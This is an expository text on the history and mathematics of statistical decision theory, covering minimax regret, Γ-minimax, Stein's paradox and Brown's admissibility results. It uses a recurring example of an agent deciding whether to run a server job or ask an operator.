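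Minimax regret takes account of evidence but not of opinion. Savage imagined an even-money bet, offered in the early 1950s, that American cars would no longer use internal combustion engines by 1970. Taking the bet and refusing it each have a regret of 0 or 1, depending on the outcome, so minimizing the maximum regret means tossing a coin. Savage expected his readers to think that betting against the change was a very sound investment. He found the rule acceptable mainly when the guaranteed regret is small compared with what other serious options put at risk, and thought that cheap observations often make it that small.

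### The price of a guarantee

Regret doesn't remove the difficulties of minimax when a statistician estimates a quantity with squared error. The best possible loss is then zero in every state, so minimax loss and minimax regret are the same criterion. Hodges and Lehmann derived the minimax estimator for one of the most common problems of this kind, estimating a probability $\theta$ from $X$ successes in $n$ trials.

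Consider estimators of the form $(X+a)/(n+2a)$, which act as if the statistician had seen $a$ extra successes and $a$ extra failures. The risk is

$$\frac{n\theta(1-\theta)+a^2(1-2\theta)^2}{(n+2a)^2}.$$

Choosing $a=\sqrt n/2$ makes the numerator $n/4$, which does not depend on $\theta$. The resulting estimator is also the Bayes rule for a beta prior with both parameters equal to $\sqrt n/2$, which is symmetric around 1/2. Because the estimator's risk is constant, its worst-case risk equals its average risk, so it is minimax by Wald's test from the previous section.

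For $n=100$ the estimator is $(X+5)/110$, with a risk of $1/484$, or 0.00207, for every $\theta$. The plain frequency $X/100$ has a risk of $\theta(1-\theta)/100$:

| True probability | Risk of $X/100$ | Risk of $(X+5)/110$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00250 | 0.00207 |
| 0.3 | 0.00210 | 0.00207 |
| 0.2 | 0.00160 | 0.00207 |
| 0.1 | 0.00090 | 0.00207 |
| 0.01 | 0.00010 | 0.00207 |

The plain frequency has lower risk when $\theta$ is below about 0.29 or above 0.71. The minimax estimator compares less favorably as the number of trials grows. With 100,000 trials, the frequency's risk at $\theta=1/2$ is only 0.6% higher than the minimax estimator's, and it is no higher once $\theta$ is 0.04 away from 1/2. At $\theta=0.8$, the minimax estimator's risk is 55% higher than the frequency's.

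Savage, who credits the example to Herman Rubin, accepted it as a valid objection. He calculated that with 100,000 trials, anyone who gives less than 0.84 probability to $\theta$ lying between 0.4 and 0.6 should prefer the plain frequency. The least favourable prior is also hard to take seriously as a belief, because it depends on the sample size. Its standard deviation is 0.15 for 100 trials and 0.05 for 10,000, so anyone who held it would have to think the coin more likely to be close to fair when a longer experiment was planned.

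The result also depends heavily on how error is measured. If the squared error is divided by $\theta(1-\theta)$, so that a given error counts for more when $\theta$ is near 0 or 1, the plain frequency is minimax (Hoff, 2013, *Minimax estimation*). Choosing a loss function for convenience may therefore also determine the estimator.

### Averages under a cap

Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed a compromise between Bayes and minimax. The statistician guesses a prior from past experience and minimises average risk under it, but considers only rules whose worst-case risk exceeds the minimax value by no more than a chosen amount. The prior determines the choice among these rules, and the cap limits the risk if the prior is wrong.

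Suppose past experience suggests that servers change about one time in twenty, so $p=0.05$. With no cap the best rule is to run the job every time. Its average loss is 0.5, but it loses 10 on a changed server. The minimax value is 5, so a cap of 8 allows an excess of 3. If the agent mixes "always run" and "ask only on an alarm" equally, its risks are 0.3 and 8. The average loss is

$$0.95\times0.3+0.05\times8=0.685.$$

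No rule within the cap does better. Other caps give:

| Highest risk allowed | Best rule for $p=0.05$ | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Always run | 0.5 |
| 8 | Half "always run", half "ask only on an alarm" | 0.685 |
| 6 | Ask only on an alarm | 0.87 |
| 5 | Always ask | 3.1 |

Reducing the worst-case loss from 10 to 6 adds 0.37 to the average loss, while reducing it from 6 to 5 adds another 2.23. Pure minimax requires the second reduction, but judging from the table, few people who believed $p$ was anywhere near 0.05 would accept the added average loss.

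As the previous section showed, this mixture is a Bayes rule only for $p=3/23$ (0.130), so under a cap of 8 the agent behaves as if changes were more than twice as likely as it thinks. That is a reasonable way to hedge a guess, but someone still has to choose the cap. Savage made a similar complaint about the statistician Jacob Wolfowitz's suggestion that a person might disregard differences in income below some small amount. Savage wrote that the amount would be personal and ill defined as well.

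### An option nobody picks

The main objection to regret is that it depends on which options are available. Suppose the alarm is broken, so the agent has no data, and company policy forbids running the job unsupervised. The agent can ask the operator, with losses of 3 and 5 as before, or rebuild the server first, with a loss of 7 if nothing has changed and 0 if something has. To keep the arithmetic simple, the agent is not allowed to randomise.

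With two options, the lowest possible losses are 3 and 0. Asking has regrets of 0 and 5, and rebuilding has regrets of 4 and 0, so the agent should rebuild. Now the company lifts the ban, and the agent may also run the job, with losses of 0 and 10:

| Action | Loss (unchanged, changed) | Regret without "run" | Regret with "run" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 3, 5 | 0, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Rebuild | 7, 0 | 4, 0 | 7, 0 |
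| Run | 0, 10 | – | 0, 10 |

The highest regrets are now 5, 7 and 10, so the agent should ask. Adding the new option has reversed the agent's choice between the old ones, even though the agent doesn't take it. If the agent may randomise, the effect is weaker. The probability of asking rises from 4/9 to 7/9, and the probability of running stays at zero.

Savage attributes the objection to Herman Chernoff, and compares the behaviour to that of a customer who switches from chicken to duck on hearing that the butcher has geese. He agrees that a criterion with this property can't be said to select the best available act, but replies that nobody claimed it did. He regards minimax regret as a rule of thumb for situations in which "best" has no usable meaning.

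A defender of minimax regret can narrow the objection somewhat. Adding a dominated option never changes the regret of the existing options, because the lowest loss in each state stays the same. Only an option that would have been the best in some state can change it, and it is not absurd to care how far one fell short of that option. Still, permission to run the job is not evidence about the server. If an agent's choice between asking and rebuilding depends on that permission, the agent will be hard to audit, because its designer has to know every option it had.

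### Which axiom to give up

By the early 1950s there were several criteria and an objection to each, so theorists began to ask which general conditions each one met. The mathematician John Milnor studied the criteria axiomatically in *Games Against Nature* (1951), published in 1954. He included one due to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, which scores an act by a weighted average of its lowest and highest possible losses. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), Hurwicz had already given his own characterisation before Milnor, using axioms he took from Chernoff.

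Milnor assumed that the agent knows nothing that distinguishes one state from another, so relabelling the states should not affect the choice. Four of his other conditions separate the criteria:

| Condition | Equal-weight average | Minimax loss | Minimax regret | Hurwicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new option does not reorder the old ones | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adding the same amount to every loss in one state changes nothing | Yes | No | Yes | No |
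| Splitting a state into two identical ones changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each criterion in the table fails at least one condition. Minimax loss fails the condition about adding a constant, which is why the agent ignores the alarm. Without the unavoidable loss of 5 on a changed server, the agent would use it. An equal-weight average depends on how the agent counts states. If it lists "changed by a colleague" and "changed by an intruder" separately, the probability of a change rises to 2/3. An agent with a real prior avoids this by dividing the probability of a change between the two, but it has then dropped Milnor's assumption that the states are interchangeable.

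Milnor's axioms support minimax loss less generally than the table suggests. Puppe and Schlag (2006) showed that the axioms single out minimax loss only if the ranges of possible payoffs in different states overlap. If some states are always worse than the others, the axioms also permit a criterion that ignores the bad states. In the server job, the losses run from 0 to 3 on an unchanged server and from 5 to 10 on a changed one. If those were the only losses possible, Milnor's axioms would not require the agent to ask every time. Puppe and Schlag found that the axiomatic case for minimax regret depends on the payoff ranges in a similar way.

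Stoye (2011) rebuilt the classification for Wald's risk functions. The axiom that selects minimax regret over minimax loss is *independence*, from expected utility theory. It requires an agent who prefers one rule to another to keep that preference when there is a fixed chance that a third rule will replace whichever one the agent picks.

Minimax loss violates this in the case of the working alarm. Always asking, with risks (3, 5), beats asking only on an alarm, with risks (0.6, 6). Now suppose that, whichever the agent picks, there is an even chance that the operator rebuilds the server, with risks (7, 0). The risks become (5, 2.5) for always asking and (3.8, 3) for asking only on an alarm. The worst cases are now 5 and 3.8, so the preference reverses, although the operator's intervention does not depend on the agent's choice. Regret avoids the reversal because an even chance of the same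 intervention under every option halves all the regrets. The choice between the two criteria therefore depends on whether one objects more to preferences that change with such interventions or to preferences that change with options nobody takes.

### How Savage came to reject minimax

Savage's 1954 book contains two theories. In the first half, he set out postulates for a rational person's preferences and derived from them a *personal probability*, a degree of belief that the person's choices reveal. One postulate requires the person to be able to rank all acts. Another, the *sure-thing principle*, says that if two acts have the same consequences in some states, the preference between them should depend only on the other states. Minimax loss violates this principle. Acts with losses (0, 10) and (3, 10) differ only when the server is unchanged, where the first is better, but minimax loss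 ranks them equally because their worst cases tie. Minimax regret violates the ranking postulate, because the order of two acts can depend on which other acts are available. Savage pointed out that a ranking that respects the sure-thing principle practically defines a personal probability. A statistician who accepts the principle but rejects personal probability therefore has to give up the ranking.

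In the second half, he tried to use personal probability to justify the standard methods of statistics, including minimax. He thought statistics had to deal with vague opinions and disagreement between people, which his theory of a single rational person left out. For disagreement, he proposed a group version of minimax regret. Each member computes each rule's regret from their own probabilities, and the group picks the rule whose highest regret for any member is lowest.

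Savage illustrated the rule with Peter and Paul, who must make one joint bet on which side won a large vote. Peter is certain that 55% voted in favour, Paul that 55% voted against. If they agree to bet on whichever side leads in a random sample of 1,001 ballots, each expects the sample to favour his side and thinks the chance of losing is about 0.0008. Savage called the rule "flagrantly undemocratic", since an opinion counts the same whether one member holds it or a hundred do. He also noted that members have a reason to lie about their probabilities, and that after seeing the sample, either Peter or Paul will wish he could break the agreement.

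The larger project failed. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, calls it a fiasco that Savage himself acknowledged, and asks how a project that failed in statistics became the standard account of rationality in economics. Savage then turned to new methods built on priors, according to *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, though statisticians were slow to adopt them. In his 1971 preface to the second edition, he called the promise to justify the standard methods "rash and unfulfilled" and put minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices.

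Savage continued to respect admissibility. Citing his work of 1961 and 1962, he argued that studying it carefully leads "almost inexorably" to personal probabilities, though he granted that he did not mean this as a mathematically final claim. The complete class theorem gives this view some support, but it leaves open the choice of prior, which was the source of his worry about vagueness.

### Regret in treatment choice

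Some econometricians who study how to choose medical treatments and public policies still defend minimax regret. A health authority often has no prior that everyone affected would accept, and minimax loss is of little use to it, for the reason Savage gave. Suppose the standard treatment is known to cure half of all patients and a new one has an unknown cure rate. Any rule that could adopt the new treatment might adopt one that cures fewer than half, so the minimax rule is to keep the standard treatment whatever the trial shows.

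Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, defends minimax regret as the choice that is "uniformly nearest to optimal". He argues that a planner without a credible prior can still ask for a rule that is never far from the best, though he doesn't present minimax regret as the only rational criterion.

He applies this to the *empirical success rule*, prescribing whichever treatment did better on average in the trial. Manski cites work from 2004 to 2019, by himself, Stoye, Keisuke Hirano, Jack Porter, Toru Kitagawa and Aleksey Tetenov, as showing that decision theory supports this rule when the data come from an ideal randomised trial. With observational data the rule may do badly, because doctors may have given the two treatments to different kinds of patient.

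A rough calculation shows why the criterion matters in practice. In a trial with 100 patients on each of two treatments and cure rates near one half, the highest regret under the empirical success rule is about 0.012, or 1.2 lost cures per 100 future patients. It occurs when the cure rates differ by about five percentage points. If the authority instead adopts the new treatment only when it is significantly better in a one-sided test at the 5% level, the highest regret is about 0.059, nearly five times as much. It occurs when the new treatment is about ten points better, because the authority still keeps the old one 57% of the time. Manski's 2026 complaint about the error thresholds used in clinical trials concerns losses of this kind.

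This doesn't answer Chernoff's objection or Savage's car-engine bet. A third treatment that would be best in some state can still affect the choice between the other two, even if no doctor ever prescribes it, though Chernoff's objection matters less when regulators have fixed the list of treatments before the trial. Savage's bet remains a problem because a planner who knows something about the probabilities should not have to ignore that knowledge. Manski mentions a hybrid rule for a planner who can narrow the probabilities down without settling on one prior, which is to minimise the highest *average* regret over the remaining priors.

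## 1951–1971: Infinitely many states, and Stein's discovery

Wald's 1950 theorems did not cover one of the most familiar problems in statistics, estimating a quantity from several measurements with normally distributed errors. The usual estimate is the average of the measurements. The true value could be any real number, so there are infinitely many states. Statisticians needed about twenty years to work out when the average is admissible and how it relates to Bayes rules. The answer depends on how many quantities are estimated at once.

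The average of several such measurements is normally distributed around the true value. We can therefore treat it as a single observation $X$ with unknown mean $\mu$, and choose the unit of measurement so that its variance is 1. The loss is the squared error. The usual estimator of $\mu$ is $X$, and its risk is 1 whatever $\mu$ is.

### A sensible rule with no prior

Give $\mu$ a normal prior with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$. The Bayes rule and its average risk are

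$$\delta_\tau(X)=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+1}\,X,\qquad r=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+1}.$$

With $\tau=10$, the rule multiplies the observation by 0.99. As $\tau$ grows, the rule gets closer to $X$ but never reaches it, and no other prior has $X$ as its Bayes rule either. Suppose $X$ were the Bayes rule for some prior with finite variance, so that the mean of $\mu$ given $X$ was always $X$. Then the average of $X\mu$ would equal the average of $X^2$. But the mean of $X$ given $\mu$ is $\mu$, so the average of $X\mu$ also equals the average of $\mu^2$. The averages of $X^2$ and $\mu^2$ would then be equal, which is impossible because $X$ is $\mu$ plus independent noise, which makes the average of $X^2$ larger by 1.

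In the finite theorem, we divided the weights of a separating hyperplane by their total to get a prior. The weights that fit the usual estimator are the same for every value of $\mu$, so their total is infinite and we can't divide by it. Taking a limit of the normal priors doesn't help either, because they spread out as $\tau$ grows and don't converge to a prior.

Statisticians tried two substitutes, and *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) traces their history. The first is to accept limits of Bayes rules, which include every admissible rule under fairly general conditions. The second is to use an *improper prior*, a set of weights on the states with an infinite total. Bayes' theorem often still works. With equal weights on all values of $\mu$, the weights after observing $X$ are proportional to $e^{-(\mu-X)^2/2}$, which has a finite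 total, and their mean is $X$. This makes the usual estimator a *generalised Bayes rule*. For a broad family of distributions that includes the normal, and for well-behaved losses, every admissible estimator is a generalised Bayes rule.

An improper prior is hard to interpret as a belief. Suppose two people each write down a positive whole number, and you try to treat all numbers as equally likely. Whichever person's number you see, you should be practically certain that the other's is larger, since only finitely many numbers are no larger than the one you saw. No probability you could give beforehand to "the second person's number is larger" is consistent with both conclusions.

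There is also a mathematical problem: a rule can be inadmissible even if it is both a limit of Bayes rules and a generalised Bayes rule.

### Blyth's proof

Proving admissibility therefore requires a further argument, which Blyth (1951) gave in *On Minimax Statistical Decision Procedures and their Admissibility*. He allowed the loss to be any nondecreasing function of the size of the error and included the cost of observations. For squared error and a single observation, the argument is short.

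Suppose some rule dominates $X$. Its risk is at most 1 everywhere and below 1 somewhere. Risk functions in this problem are continuous, so on some interval of length $\ell$ its risk is at most $1-\varepsilon$, for some $\varepsilon>0$. Now average over the normal prior with a large standard deviation $\tau$. The prior gives the interval a probability of about $0.4\,\ell/\tau$, so the rule beats $X$ on average by at least about $0.4\,\varepsilon\ell/\tau$. But no rule can beat $X$ by more than the Bayes rule does, and the Bayes rule beats it by only

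$$1-\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+1}=\frac{1}{\tau^2+1}.$$

This falls like $1/\tau^2$, while the supposed advantage falls only like $1/\tau$. For an interval of length 1, taking $\tau=1{,}000$ limits $\varepsilon$ to about 0.0025, and increasing $\tau$ pushes that limit toward zero. Therefore $\varepsilon$ cannot be positive, and $X$ is admissible.

The same calculation shows where trouble might start. With $d$ unknown means, the Bayes rule's advantage still falls like $1/\tau^2$, but the probability of a fixed region falls like $1/\tau^d$. With two means the rates are equal, so normal priors prove nothing. Priors that fade out more slowly settle the case. Brown, George and Xu (2008), in *Admissible Predictive Density Estimation*, describe a sequence that Brown and Hwang used in 1982. The weight is 1 up to distance 1 from the origin, then falls as

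$$\left(1-\frac{\log r}{\log n}\right)^2$$

until it reaches zero at distance $n$. Under these weights no rule can beat $X$ by more than $8\pi/\log n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows, while the weight near the origin stays the same. So $X$ is admissible for two means. For three or more, no sequence of priors works.

### Three means or more

Wald had tried to prove a one-dimensional version of this result in 1939. In *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, James and Stein found his proof unconvincing because he changed the order of integration without checking that this was valid. They knew of no counterexample to his theorem. The analogous argument in higher dimensions looks only slightly less plausible, but its conclusion is false.

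Stein (1956) had published the counterexample in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*. There are $d$ unknown means, with one observation of each, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors. The usual estimator takes each observation as the estimate of its mean and has risk $d$. Stein proved that it is admissible for one or two means and inadmissible for three or more. He thanked John Tukey and Herbert Robbins, who "helped break down my conviction that the usual procedure must be admissible".

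The usual estimator is nevertheless minimax for every $d$. Under the normal priors, the lowest possible average risk is $d\tau^2/(\tau^2+1)$, which approaches $d$ as $\tau$ grows, so every rule has a worst-case risk of at least $d$. Under squared error, a minimax rule is also a minimax regret rule, so a rule can satisfy both criteria even though another rule dominates it.

Suppose the agent from the server job looks after ten servers and wants to estimate how far each one's response time has drifted from its documented value. It has one measurement of each drift, with an error variance of 1. The sum of the squared measurements, $|X|^2$, averages $|\mu|^2+d$, where $|\mu|^2$ is the sum of the squared true drifts and $d$ is the number of servers, because each error adds 1. If no server has drifted, the true sum is 0 but the measured one averages 10. Stein pointed out that with many means this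 excess is predictable, so the usual estimate, which is just the measurements themselves, is almost certainly too far from the origin. Moving all the estimates towards the origin corrects for this.

Stein's first version of the correction served only to prove his point. In 1961 he and Willard James gave an explicit formula:

$$\hat\mu=\left(1-\frac{d-2}{|X|^2}\right)X.$$

### Deriving the risk

James and Stein calculated the risk through a long series expansion. Stein later found a quicker method, based on integration by parts. The standard normal density $\varphi$ satisfies $\varphi'(z)=-z\varphi(z)$, so for any smooth function $g$ that does not grow too fast,

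$$E\big[(X_i-\mu_i)\,g(X)\big]=E\left[\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}(X)\right].$$

Expanding the loss of the James–Stein estimator gives

$$|\hat\mu-\mu|^2=|X-\mu|^2-2(d-2)\sum_i\frac{(X_i-\mu_i)X_i}{|X|^2}+\frac{(d-2)^2}{|X|^2}.$$

The first term has expectation $d$. For the middle term we apply the identity with $g(x)=x_i/|x|^2$, whose derivative is $1/|x|^2-2x_i^2/|x|^4$. Summed over all $d$ components, the derivatives come to $(d-2)/|x|^2$. The middle term therefore has expectation $-2(d-2)^2E[1/|X|^2]$, and half of it cancels against the last term:

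$$R(\mu,\hat\mu)=d-(d-2)^2\,E\left[\frac{1}{|X|^2}\right].$$

(The function $g$ blows up at the origin, but with three or more means $X$ comes near the origin so rarely that the expectations are finite.)

The quantity subtracted is always positive, so the estimator beats the usual one in every state. When all the means are zero, $E[1/|X|^2]=1/(d-2)$ and the risk is 2, however many means there are. For ten servers that have all drifted by the same amount, the risks are:

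| Drift of every server | Usual estimator | James–Stein |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 10 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 9.3 |

The advantage is large only near the origin, and the choice of origin is arbitrary. An estimator that pulls the estimates towards any other point fixed in advance would also dominate the usual estimator, with most of the gain near that point. Stein noted that for three or more means any admissible estimator involves such a choice. The usual estimator avoids the choice by treating all locations alike, but its risk is higher whatever the true means are.

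James and Stein reported that several people suspected the result came from using an unbounded loss, which many considered unreasonable. They showed that a similar estimator still improves on the usual one under some bounded losses, and stated without proof that the errors need not be normally distributed. The result depends more on adding up the errors. If the loss is the largest single error instead of a sum, Stein expected that little or no improvement might be possible.

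### Eighteen batters

The formula makes more sense when compared with the Bayes rule for a normal prior, which multiplies $X$ by $1-1/(\tau^2+1)$. An agent that doesn't know $\tau$ can estimate it from the spread of the observations, since under this prior the average of $(d-2)/|X|^2$ is $1/(\tau^2+1)$. The James–Stein estimator behaves like a Bayes rule whose prior is estimated from the data. Unlike a Bayes rule with a guessed $\tau$, it has a risk below $d$ even if the prior is badly wrong.

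Bradley Efron and Carl Morris (1977), in *Stein's Paradox in Statistics*, used the method to predict 18 major-league players' batting averages for the rest of the 1970 season from their first 45 at-bats. They pulled the estimates towards the group's average, .265, instead of zero. The early averages varied little more than they would by chance, so the estimator moved each one about four-fifths of the way to .265. For Roberto Clemente, who had started at .400, the method predicted .294, and he hit .346.

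The early averages had a total squared error of 0.077, against 0.022 for the James–Stein estimates, a ratio of 3.5. The James–Stein estimate was closer for 16 of the 18 players. This is a favourable case, since professional players in one league have similar abilities. If the eighteen quantities had been unrelated and far apart, the estimator would have changed the averages very little and barely reduced the error.

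### A lower total can hide a worse estimate

The guarantee covers the sum of the errors, and a single component can do worse. Suppose one of the ten servers has drifted by 4 and the other nine have not drifted. The total risk falls from 10 to 7.2. The expected squared error falls from 1 to about 0.47 on each of the nine unchanged servers, but rises to 2.9 on the changed one. The estimator pulls the one real change towards zero because the other nine measurements are small. If the purpose of monitoring is to find the server that changed, total squared error is the wrong loss, and this is the wrong estimator.

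The effect grows with the number of components. Stein calculated that for large $d$, the error on one component can rise from 1 to about $d/4$, which he thought would be intolerable for certain purposes. He advised splitting a large collection of means into groups and treating each group separately.

The James–Stein estimator is also inadmissible. When $|X|^2$ is below $d-2$, the factor multiplying $X$ is negative, so each estimated drift has the opposite sign to its measurement. With ten unchanged servers, this happens 37% of the time. Replacing the negative factor with zero gives a better estimator in every state, and lowers the risk from 2 to 1.26 when no server has drifted. This version is still inadmissible, because admissible rules in this problem are generalised Bayes rules, which are smooth, and it has a kink where the factor reaches zero.

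Some admissible rules dominate the usual estimator. As Brown and colleagues recount, Stein showed in 1974 that the generalised Bayes rule for the improper prior $|\mu|^{-(d-2)}$ does so when there are three or more means. William Strawderman had already found Bayes rules for proper priors that dominate the usual estimator when there are five or more. With five or more means, a rule can therefore be Bayes, admissible and minimax at once.

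### Admissibility and random motion

In *Admissible Estimators, Recurrent Diffusions, and Insoluble Boundary Value Problems*, Brown (1971) offered an explanation of why the change comes at three, connecting it to the theory of random motion. Maruyama and Strawderman (2021), in *A Review of Brown 1971 (in)admissibility results*, write that his paper "nearly completely settles" which estimators of normal means are admissible.

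A particle moves at random through $d$-dimensional space, with no preferred direction. In one or two dimensions, it is certain to return to the neighbourhood of its starting point, and mathematicians call such a process *recurrent*. In three or more dimensions, it may never return. If it starts at distance $r > 1$ from the centre of a ball of radius 1, it has probability $1/r^{d-2}$ of ever reaching the ball, so in three dimensions a particle starting at distance 10 has a 10% chance.

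Brown attached a random process of this kind to each generalised Bayes estimator. At every point, the process drifts in the direction the estimator moves an observation there. Under technical conditions, the estimator is admissible exactly when the process is recurrent. The usual estimator doesn't move the observation, so its process has no drift and is recurrent only in one or two dimensions.

The connection appears in Blyth's method. To prove admissibility, we need weights that equal 1 near the origin and fall to zero far away, gradually enough that no rule can gain much from knowing them. For two means, the function $1-\log r/\log n$ in Brown and Hwang's weights is the probability that a particle at distance $r$ reaches the unit disc before it reaches distance $n$. As $n$ grows, this probability goes to 1 everywhere, so the weights become as flat as we need. With three means, it goes to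 $1/r$ instead, so the weights cannot be made flat enough and a rival rule can always gain some fixed amount.

Brown's result also explains the constant in the James–Stein formula. Far from the origin, the estimator for the prior $|\mu|^{-(d-2)}$ moves an observation inwards by about $(d-2)/|X|$, just as the James–Stein estimator does. With that much inward drift, the particle's distance from the origin behaves as it would in two dimensions without drift, so the process is recurrent. If the drift were weaker at long range, the particle could escape to infinity.

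The link extends beyond the usual estimator of normal means. Johnstone (2019), in *Larry Brown's Work on Admissibility*, credits Brown with showing that estimators that treat all locations alike are generally inadmissible in three or more dimensions.

### Infinitesimal weights

After 1971 statisticians could decide admissibility in many particular problems, but they had no general counterpart of the finite theorem. Every extension of that theorem needed assumptions about compactness, continuity or the family of distributions. Duanmu and Roy removed these assumptions by using *nonstandard analysis* to change the number system instead of the priors. Nonstandard analysis is a branch of logic that adds infinite numbers and *infinitesimals* to the real line. An infinitesimal here is a positive number smaller than every ordinary positive number.

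With such numbers, a single prior can replace Blyth's whole sequence. If one unknown mean has a normal prior with an infinite standard deviation $K$, the average risk of the usual estimator, $X$, exceeds the lowest possible by $1/(K^2+1)$, which is infinitesimal. The prior gives every ordinary interval a probability of order $1/K$, which is also infinitesimal but infinitely larger than this gap. A rule that dominated $X$ would therefore have to lower the average risk by more than the gap, which is impossible.

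Duanmu and Roy's general theorem concerns *extended admissibility*, a weaker property than admissibility. A rule is extended admissible if no other rule beats it by at least some fixed positive amount in every state. They proved that a rule with finite risk has this property exactly when its average risk under some nonstandard prior is within an infinitesimal of the lowest possible. The usual estimator of ten means is extended admissible even though it is inadmissible. A rule that beat it by a fixed amount everywhere would have a worst-case risk below 10, which is impossible because the usual estimator is minimax.

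Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021) closed this gap in *Admissibility Is Bayes Optimality with Infinitesimals*. If the agent may randomise, a rule is admissible exactly when it is Bayes for a prior that gives every ordinary state positive, possibly infinitesimal, weight. The rule has to be Bayes only among ordinary rules, not among the new ones that infinitesimals make possible.

That restriction matters for the forecaster who always announces a zero probability of heads. This rule is admissible, but it is Bayes for an ordinary prior only if that prior rules heads out. If heads instead has an infinitesimal probability $q$, announcing $p$ has an average loss of $q-2qp+p^2$. Announcing 0 then loses $q$, and announcing any ordinary positive $p$ loses more because $p$ is larger than $2q$. Announcing $q$ would lose slightly less, but $q$ is not an ordinary number. The forecaster's rule is therefore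 Bayes among ordinary rules for a prior that doesn't rule heads out.

The proof starts from the finite case. If a rule is admissible among the mixtures of finitely many rules, then finitely many states are enough to show that it is admissible, and the finite theorem gives a prior that puts positive weight on each of those states. Duanmu and colleagues then use nonstandard analysis to treat the full collections of rules and states as if they were finite. The converse holds, as in the finite case, because every ordinary state has positive weight.

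The theorem is useful to statisticians trying to prove that a particular rule is admissible, because it implies that a nonstandard version of Blyth's method can in principle always succeed. Duanmu and colleagues used it to show that the Graybill–Deal estimator, which combines the averages of two samples with different unknown variances, is admissible within a certain class of unbiased estimators.

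The theorem is less useful to an agent choosing a rule. Its proof shows that a prior exists but doesn't construct one, and no expert could say which infinitesimal weight a state deserves. The theorem also doesn't shorten the list of admissible rules. For the ten servers, the agent's designer still has to decide which response times to pull the estimates towards, how strongly to pull them, and whether the sum of squared errors is the right loss.

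## 1951–2005: Sets of priors between Bayes and minimax

An agent often knows something about the probabilities without knowing them exactly. Minimax and minimax regret ignore such partial knowledge, while a Bayes rule requires a precise prior. Herbert Robbins in 1951 and the British statistician I. J. Good in 1952 suggested a position in between. The agent holds a *set of priors*, containing every prior its evidence allows, and picks the rule whose highest average risk over the set is as low as possible. Statisticians write Γ for the set and call the criterion *Γ-minimax*:

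$$\min_\delta\,\max_{\pi\in\Gamma}\,r(\pi,\delta)$$

If Γ contains a single prior, the Γ-minimax rule is a Bayes rule. It is a minimax rule if Γ contains every prior, because some of those priors put all their weight on one state, which makes a rule's highest average risk equal to its highest risk in any state. Vidakovic (2000), in *Γ-Minimax*, recommends the criterion to "conservative robust Bayesians".

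In the server job, suppose records from similar servers put the probability $p$ of a change between 0.05 and 0.3, but give no reason to favour any value in that range.

| Rule | Average loss at $p=0.05$ | Average loss at $p=0.3$ | Highest loss over all priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always run | 0.5 | 3.0 | 10 |
| Ask only on an alarm | 0.87 | 2.22 | 6 |
| Always ask | 3.1 | 3.6 | 5 |

If the agent knows that $p is at most 0.3$, it should ask only when the alarm sounds, which keeps its average loss to 2.22 at most. When it knew nothing about $p$, it had to ask every time.

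All these rules do worse on a changed server, so the worst prior in the set for each of them is $p=0.3$, and the chosen rule is the Bayes rule for that prior. In general, if Γ is convex and the minimax theorem holds, a Γ-minimax rule is a Bayes rule for the least favourable prior in Γ. The agent need not believe that $p=0.3$, because the worst prior depends on the action being judged. If it could also rebuild the server, with a loss of 7 if nothing had changed and 0 otherwise, it would judge that action by $p=0.05$, where the average loss is 6.65.

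### Building the set

The most widely used recipe is one that the Swiss statistician Peter Huber published in 1964 for measurement errors. Suppose 95% of measurements have normal errors with variance 1, and the other 5% have errors from any symmetric distribution. A few huge errors can then make the variance of the average arbitrarily large. Huber's estimator limits the effect of any single measurement. With 5% contamination, it treats measurements more than about 1.4 standard deviations from the estimate as if they were 1.4 away. In large samples, its variance is then at most 26% above that of the average when all errors are normal. In his 1981 book, quoted on the website *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*, Huber argues that because robustness means insensitivity to small departures from the assumptions, the most robust procedure must be minimax in some sense.

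Robust Bayesians applied the same idea to priors. They keep weight $1-\varepsilon$ on a base prior $\pi_0$ and let the remaining weight $\varepsilon$ go to any prior at all. The worst of these priors puts all of the free weight on the state where the rule does worst, so

$$\max_{\pi\in\Gamma} r(\pi,\delta)=(1-\varepsilon)\,r(\pi_0,\delta)+\varepsilon\,\max_s R(s,\delta).$$

The criterion is a weighted average of the Bayes and minimax criteria. With a base prior of $p=0.05$ for the server and $\varepsilon=0.2$, $p$ can lie anywhere from 0.04 to 0.24, and the scores are 2.4 for always running, 1.90 for asking on an alarm and 3.48 for always asking. The agent should always run if $\varepsilon$ is below about 8.5%, ask on an alarm from there up to about 69%, and always ask beyond that. Hodges and Lehmann's cap on the worst case leads to the same three rules, but here the designer specifies how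 far to trust the prior instead of how much loss to tolerate. A rough value of $\varepsilon$ is enough, since anything between 10% and 65% leads to asking on an alarm.

The American statistician James Berger developed a broader *robust Bayesian analysis* in the 1980s, which mainly examines how much the conclusion changes as the prior varies over the set. For the server, with $p$ between 0.05 and 0.3, silence lowers the probability of a change to between 0.013 and 0.097. Asking is the better choice only when this probability is above 3/8, so the agent should run the job under every prior in the set. An alarm raises the range to between 0.17 and 0.63, and the better choice then depends on the prior. The agent can fall back on Γ-minimax or look for more evidence. A second alarm, independent of the first given the server's state, would raise the range to between 0.46 and 0.87, making asking the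 better choice under every prior.

An agent that starts with every prior can't bring them into agreement by updating on alarms. Some assign probability 1 to a change and others assign it probability 0, and no number of alarms will alter those probabilities.

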